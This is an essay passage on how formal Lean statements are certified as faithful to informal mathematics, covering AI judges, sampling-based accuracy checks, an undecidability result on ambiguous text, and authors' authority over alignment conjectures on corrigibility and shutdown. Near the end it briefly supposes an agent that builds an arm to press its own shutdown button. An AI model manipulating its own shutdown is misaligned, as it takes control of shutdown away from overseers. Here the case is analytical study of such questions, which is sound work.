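Requiring translators to agree removes nearly all translation errors but hardly any errors in the source text. More translators would not remove the source errors, because they would all work from the same faulty text.

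Somebody therefore has to vouch for a reference, but a proof of equivalence can make this much easier. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the inequality σ(n) ≤ H + e^H · log H holding for every positive whole number n, where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Someone who has never studied complex analysis can read this inequality and compare it with a Lean version. If Lean confirms that Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis implies the inequality, that reader can be sure the statement has one important consequence without judging the definition of the zeta function. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Sutherland tested whether equivalent statements follow from Alpöge's proof.

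The same issue arises for the programs that check proofs. Breitner wrote con-leche, one of the checkers in the Riemann review, after AI systems had become good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). It comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. That guarantee is also a theorem, so it means what it appears to mean only if its formal definitions of "accept" and "false" are right. Somebody has to read those definitions, but only once for all the proofs that con-leche checks.

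### Whether the judge has to be human

The argument shows that someone or something must vouch for the reference, but it doesn't show that a human must do it. Today's AI judges make too many errors to certify subtle cases alone, but a better one might be able to. If a system interpreted mathematical text as well as Bloom does, it would be arbitrary to reject its verdict just because it is a machine.

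However, measuring the system's accuracy would require comparing its verdicts with those of experts, so people would still have to judge a sample of the statements, though not every one. If experts checked 299 randomly chosen statements that the system had approved and found no mistakes, one could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the statements it approves are unfaithful. This would be much less work than reviewing thousands of statements, but the result would apply only to statements like those in the sample. A system tested on number theory might do badly on a new definition of manipulation.

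Even a 1% error rate may be too high for open problems, because provers succeed more often on unfaithful statements. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 open statements are unfaithful, and that a prover settles 6 of these and 3 of the 990 faithful ones. Two thirds of its results would then be spurious. An average error rate is useful for a benchmark, but it can't replace reading the statement behind an announced result.

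Human reviewers also have a poor record, so their approval does not guarantee that a formal statement matches the informal one. People wrote or approved the miniF2F statements, about 40% of which contained an error. They also accepted most of the 291 misformalizations that *Formal Conjectures* has since fixed. AlphaProof exposed many that reviewers had missed.

Finding a possible fault in a formal statement doesn't settle whether it is a fault. AlphaProof can find that N = 1 refutes the first Lean version of Ben Green's question about sums of two sets, and Lean confirms that the refutation is valid, but neither result establishes that Green meant only large N. People who had overlooked the case N = 1 for months could settle that in seconds once they saw it. The record suggests that machines should do most of the searching for faults, but it is much weaker evidence that they should also decide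 what counts as one.

Judging what a text most plausibly means is also different from having the authority to say what its author meant. When AlphaProof Nexus solved a real-valued variant of another problem on Green's list, Green told the researchers that he had meant complex values. An AI system might have guessed this correctly, but its guess would still have been a prediction about Green, and his answer would have overruled it if the two had differed.

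The person who posed a conjecture isn't always the one with the authority to decide whether a formal statement matches it. Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't need Riemann's approval, because mathematicians have agreed on what the hypothesis means for generations. The Clay Institute decides what its prize requires, and Bloom decides when his website marks an Erdős problem as solved. Someone with authority can also delegate it, for instance by promising to accept an AI judge's verdict. The verdict would then count because of the promise, not because the AI had discovered what the person intended.

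An author often knows what a conjecture was meant to say but cannot read Lean, while an AI system can read Lean easily but can only guess at what the author meant. The system could ask the author, "This version includes N = 1, where the answer is no. Did you mean to include it?" The author can answer without knowing any Lean, and the question is much easier than whether the formal statement as a whole is faithful.

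### The theorem on ambiguous text

A mathematical result by Bastounis and colleagues seems to rule out automatic certification. They argue that a faithful translation must resolve every ambiguity in the source, and that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop.

Bastounis and colleagues measure difficulty with the Solvability Complexity Index, which counts how many limits a computation needs. No program solves the halting problem, but one limit is enough. A procedure can run the program for n steps and answer "yes" if it has stopped and "no" otherwise. As n grows, this answer eventually becomes correct and stays correct, although we may never know that it has. Deciding whether a program stops on every possible input takes two limits, because the procedure tests the first m inputs for n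 steps each, lets n grow, and then lets m grow. According to Bastounis and colleagues, no finite number of limits is enough for the ambiguity problem.

It may seem odd that reading could be so hard. The reason is that readers use mathematical facts to choose between meanings. Someone who reads that every number has a unique prime factorization infers that "number" does not include 0, because otherwise the claim would be false. An invented example turns this habit into an impossible task. Let P be any computer program, and suppose a textbook contains this theorem:

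"For every natural number n, either n > 0 or P eventually stops."

The author counts 0 as a natural number whenever this keeps the theorem true, and otherwise starts at 1. Starting at 1 makes the theorem true whatever the program P does, while starting at 0 makes it true only if P stops. The correct reading therefore includes 0 exactly when P stops, so a method that found the correct reading for every P would solve the halting problem. Replacing "P eventually stops" with more complicated statements about whole numbers makes the task harder still, and can place it arbitrarily high in the arithmetical hierarchy.

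Results of this kind concern a single method that must handle infinitely many texts, so they do not imply that any particular text is hard to interpret. If a conjecture has two possible readings, one program can always print the first and another can always print the second, and one of them will be right for that conjecture. The results also do not imply that ordinary mathematical writing is hard to interpret, since the meaning of a term like "natural number" rarely depends on an unsolved problem.

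A translator also has options that the theorem does not allow for. It can ask the author, decline to answer, or formalize every reading separately. Formalizing every reading of Problem 741 takes three Lean statements, one for each kind of density, and nobody has to decide which Erdős meant before a prover starts. But the number of versions multiplies with each independent ambiguity, so a text with ten ambiguities of two readings each has 1,024.

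The theorem applies to people as much as to machines if a computer could in principle imitate a person's reasoning. Some philosophers deny that it could, but even if they are right, no mathematician can decide Goldbach's conjecture on demand, so human readers would also fail on a text whose meaning depended on it. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer human judges.

It also leaves out the main difficulty in the Erdős cases. The ambiguity problem has a correct answer only if something fixes the right reading of each text. In the textbook example, the author's rule and the behaviour of P fix it, and the only obstacle is that nobody can always compute the result. But even somebody who knew every truth about whole numbers could not work out from Erdős's 1997 wording of Problem 124 whether he had meant the harder question. In this situation an author has an advantage over any reader because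 they know what they meant, not because they can compute more, and a machine can get that knowledge by asking them.

### Conjectures with a single judge

In alignment theory, the author of a conjecture may be the only person who can say what it means. Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, terms such as "corrigible" and "manipulate" have no meaning fixed by long-standing convention, and there is usually no outside body like the Clay Institute to judge a proof. If a prover returns an unexpected proof, the author has to decide whether it answers the question, and seeing the proof may change their mind.

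Revising a conjecture after seeing a counterexample or an unintended proof can be legitimate. Euler's formula for solids with flat faces is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A square picture frame with mitred corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so V − E + F = 0. Mathematicians responded by restricting the formula to solids without holes, and the restricted version became one of the starting points of topology. Similarly, if someone proves that an agent "accepts shutdown" by giving it a utility function that always equals 7, whoever posed the conjecture should say that it was badly worded and write a better one.

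The danger is that an author can reject any unwelcome result this way. Suppose a prover finds a disproof, and the author replies that the counterexample isn't "really" an agent. The author may be clarifying what they always meant or making an excuse, and an outsider can tell which only from what the author wrote earlier. Soares and colleagues listed their five requirements for corrigibility in 2015, so anyone can verify that the agent indifferent to everything violates them. An author who adds a sixth requirement after seeing a proof has posed a new question, and the proof still settles the original one.

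Authors can make their later verdicts easier to trust by publishing in advance a dated Lean version of the conjecture, examples that its definitions must include or exclude, and a sentence on what they would conclude from a proof and from a disproof. When a result arrives, they can say separately whether it settles the published version and whether that version was what they meant. ARC has gone part of the way by explaining publicly why it abandoned two earlier versions of its no-coincidence conjecture.

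Authors may also accept a result too readily, especially one that supports their research programme. Li's Lean definition of "aligned" preferences admits a system that ranks guaranteed catastrophe first. A prover could derive theorems about such systems, and Li might well approve the statements because they would match his definition. A second reader who tried only a few extreme cases would be more useful here than Li's confirmation.

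For a safety theorem, whether the formal statement matches what the author meant may not be the most important question. A developer who wants to rely on the theorem needs to know whether it applies to a particular system and rules out the behaviour they are worried about. For utility indifference, even if the researchers who defined "no incentive" confirmed that a Lean version matches exactly what they meant, the developer would still have to find out whether the agent can build an arm that presses its own shutdown button.
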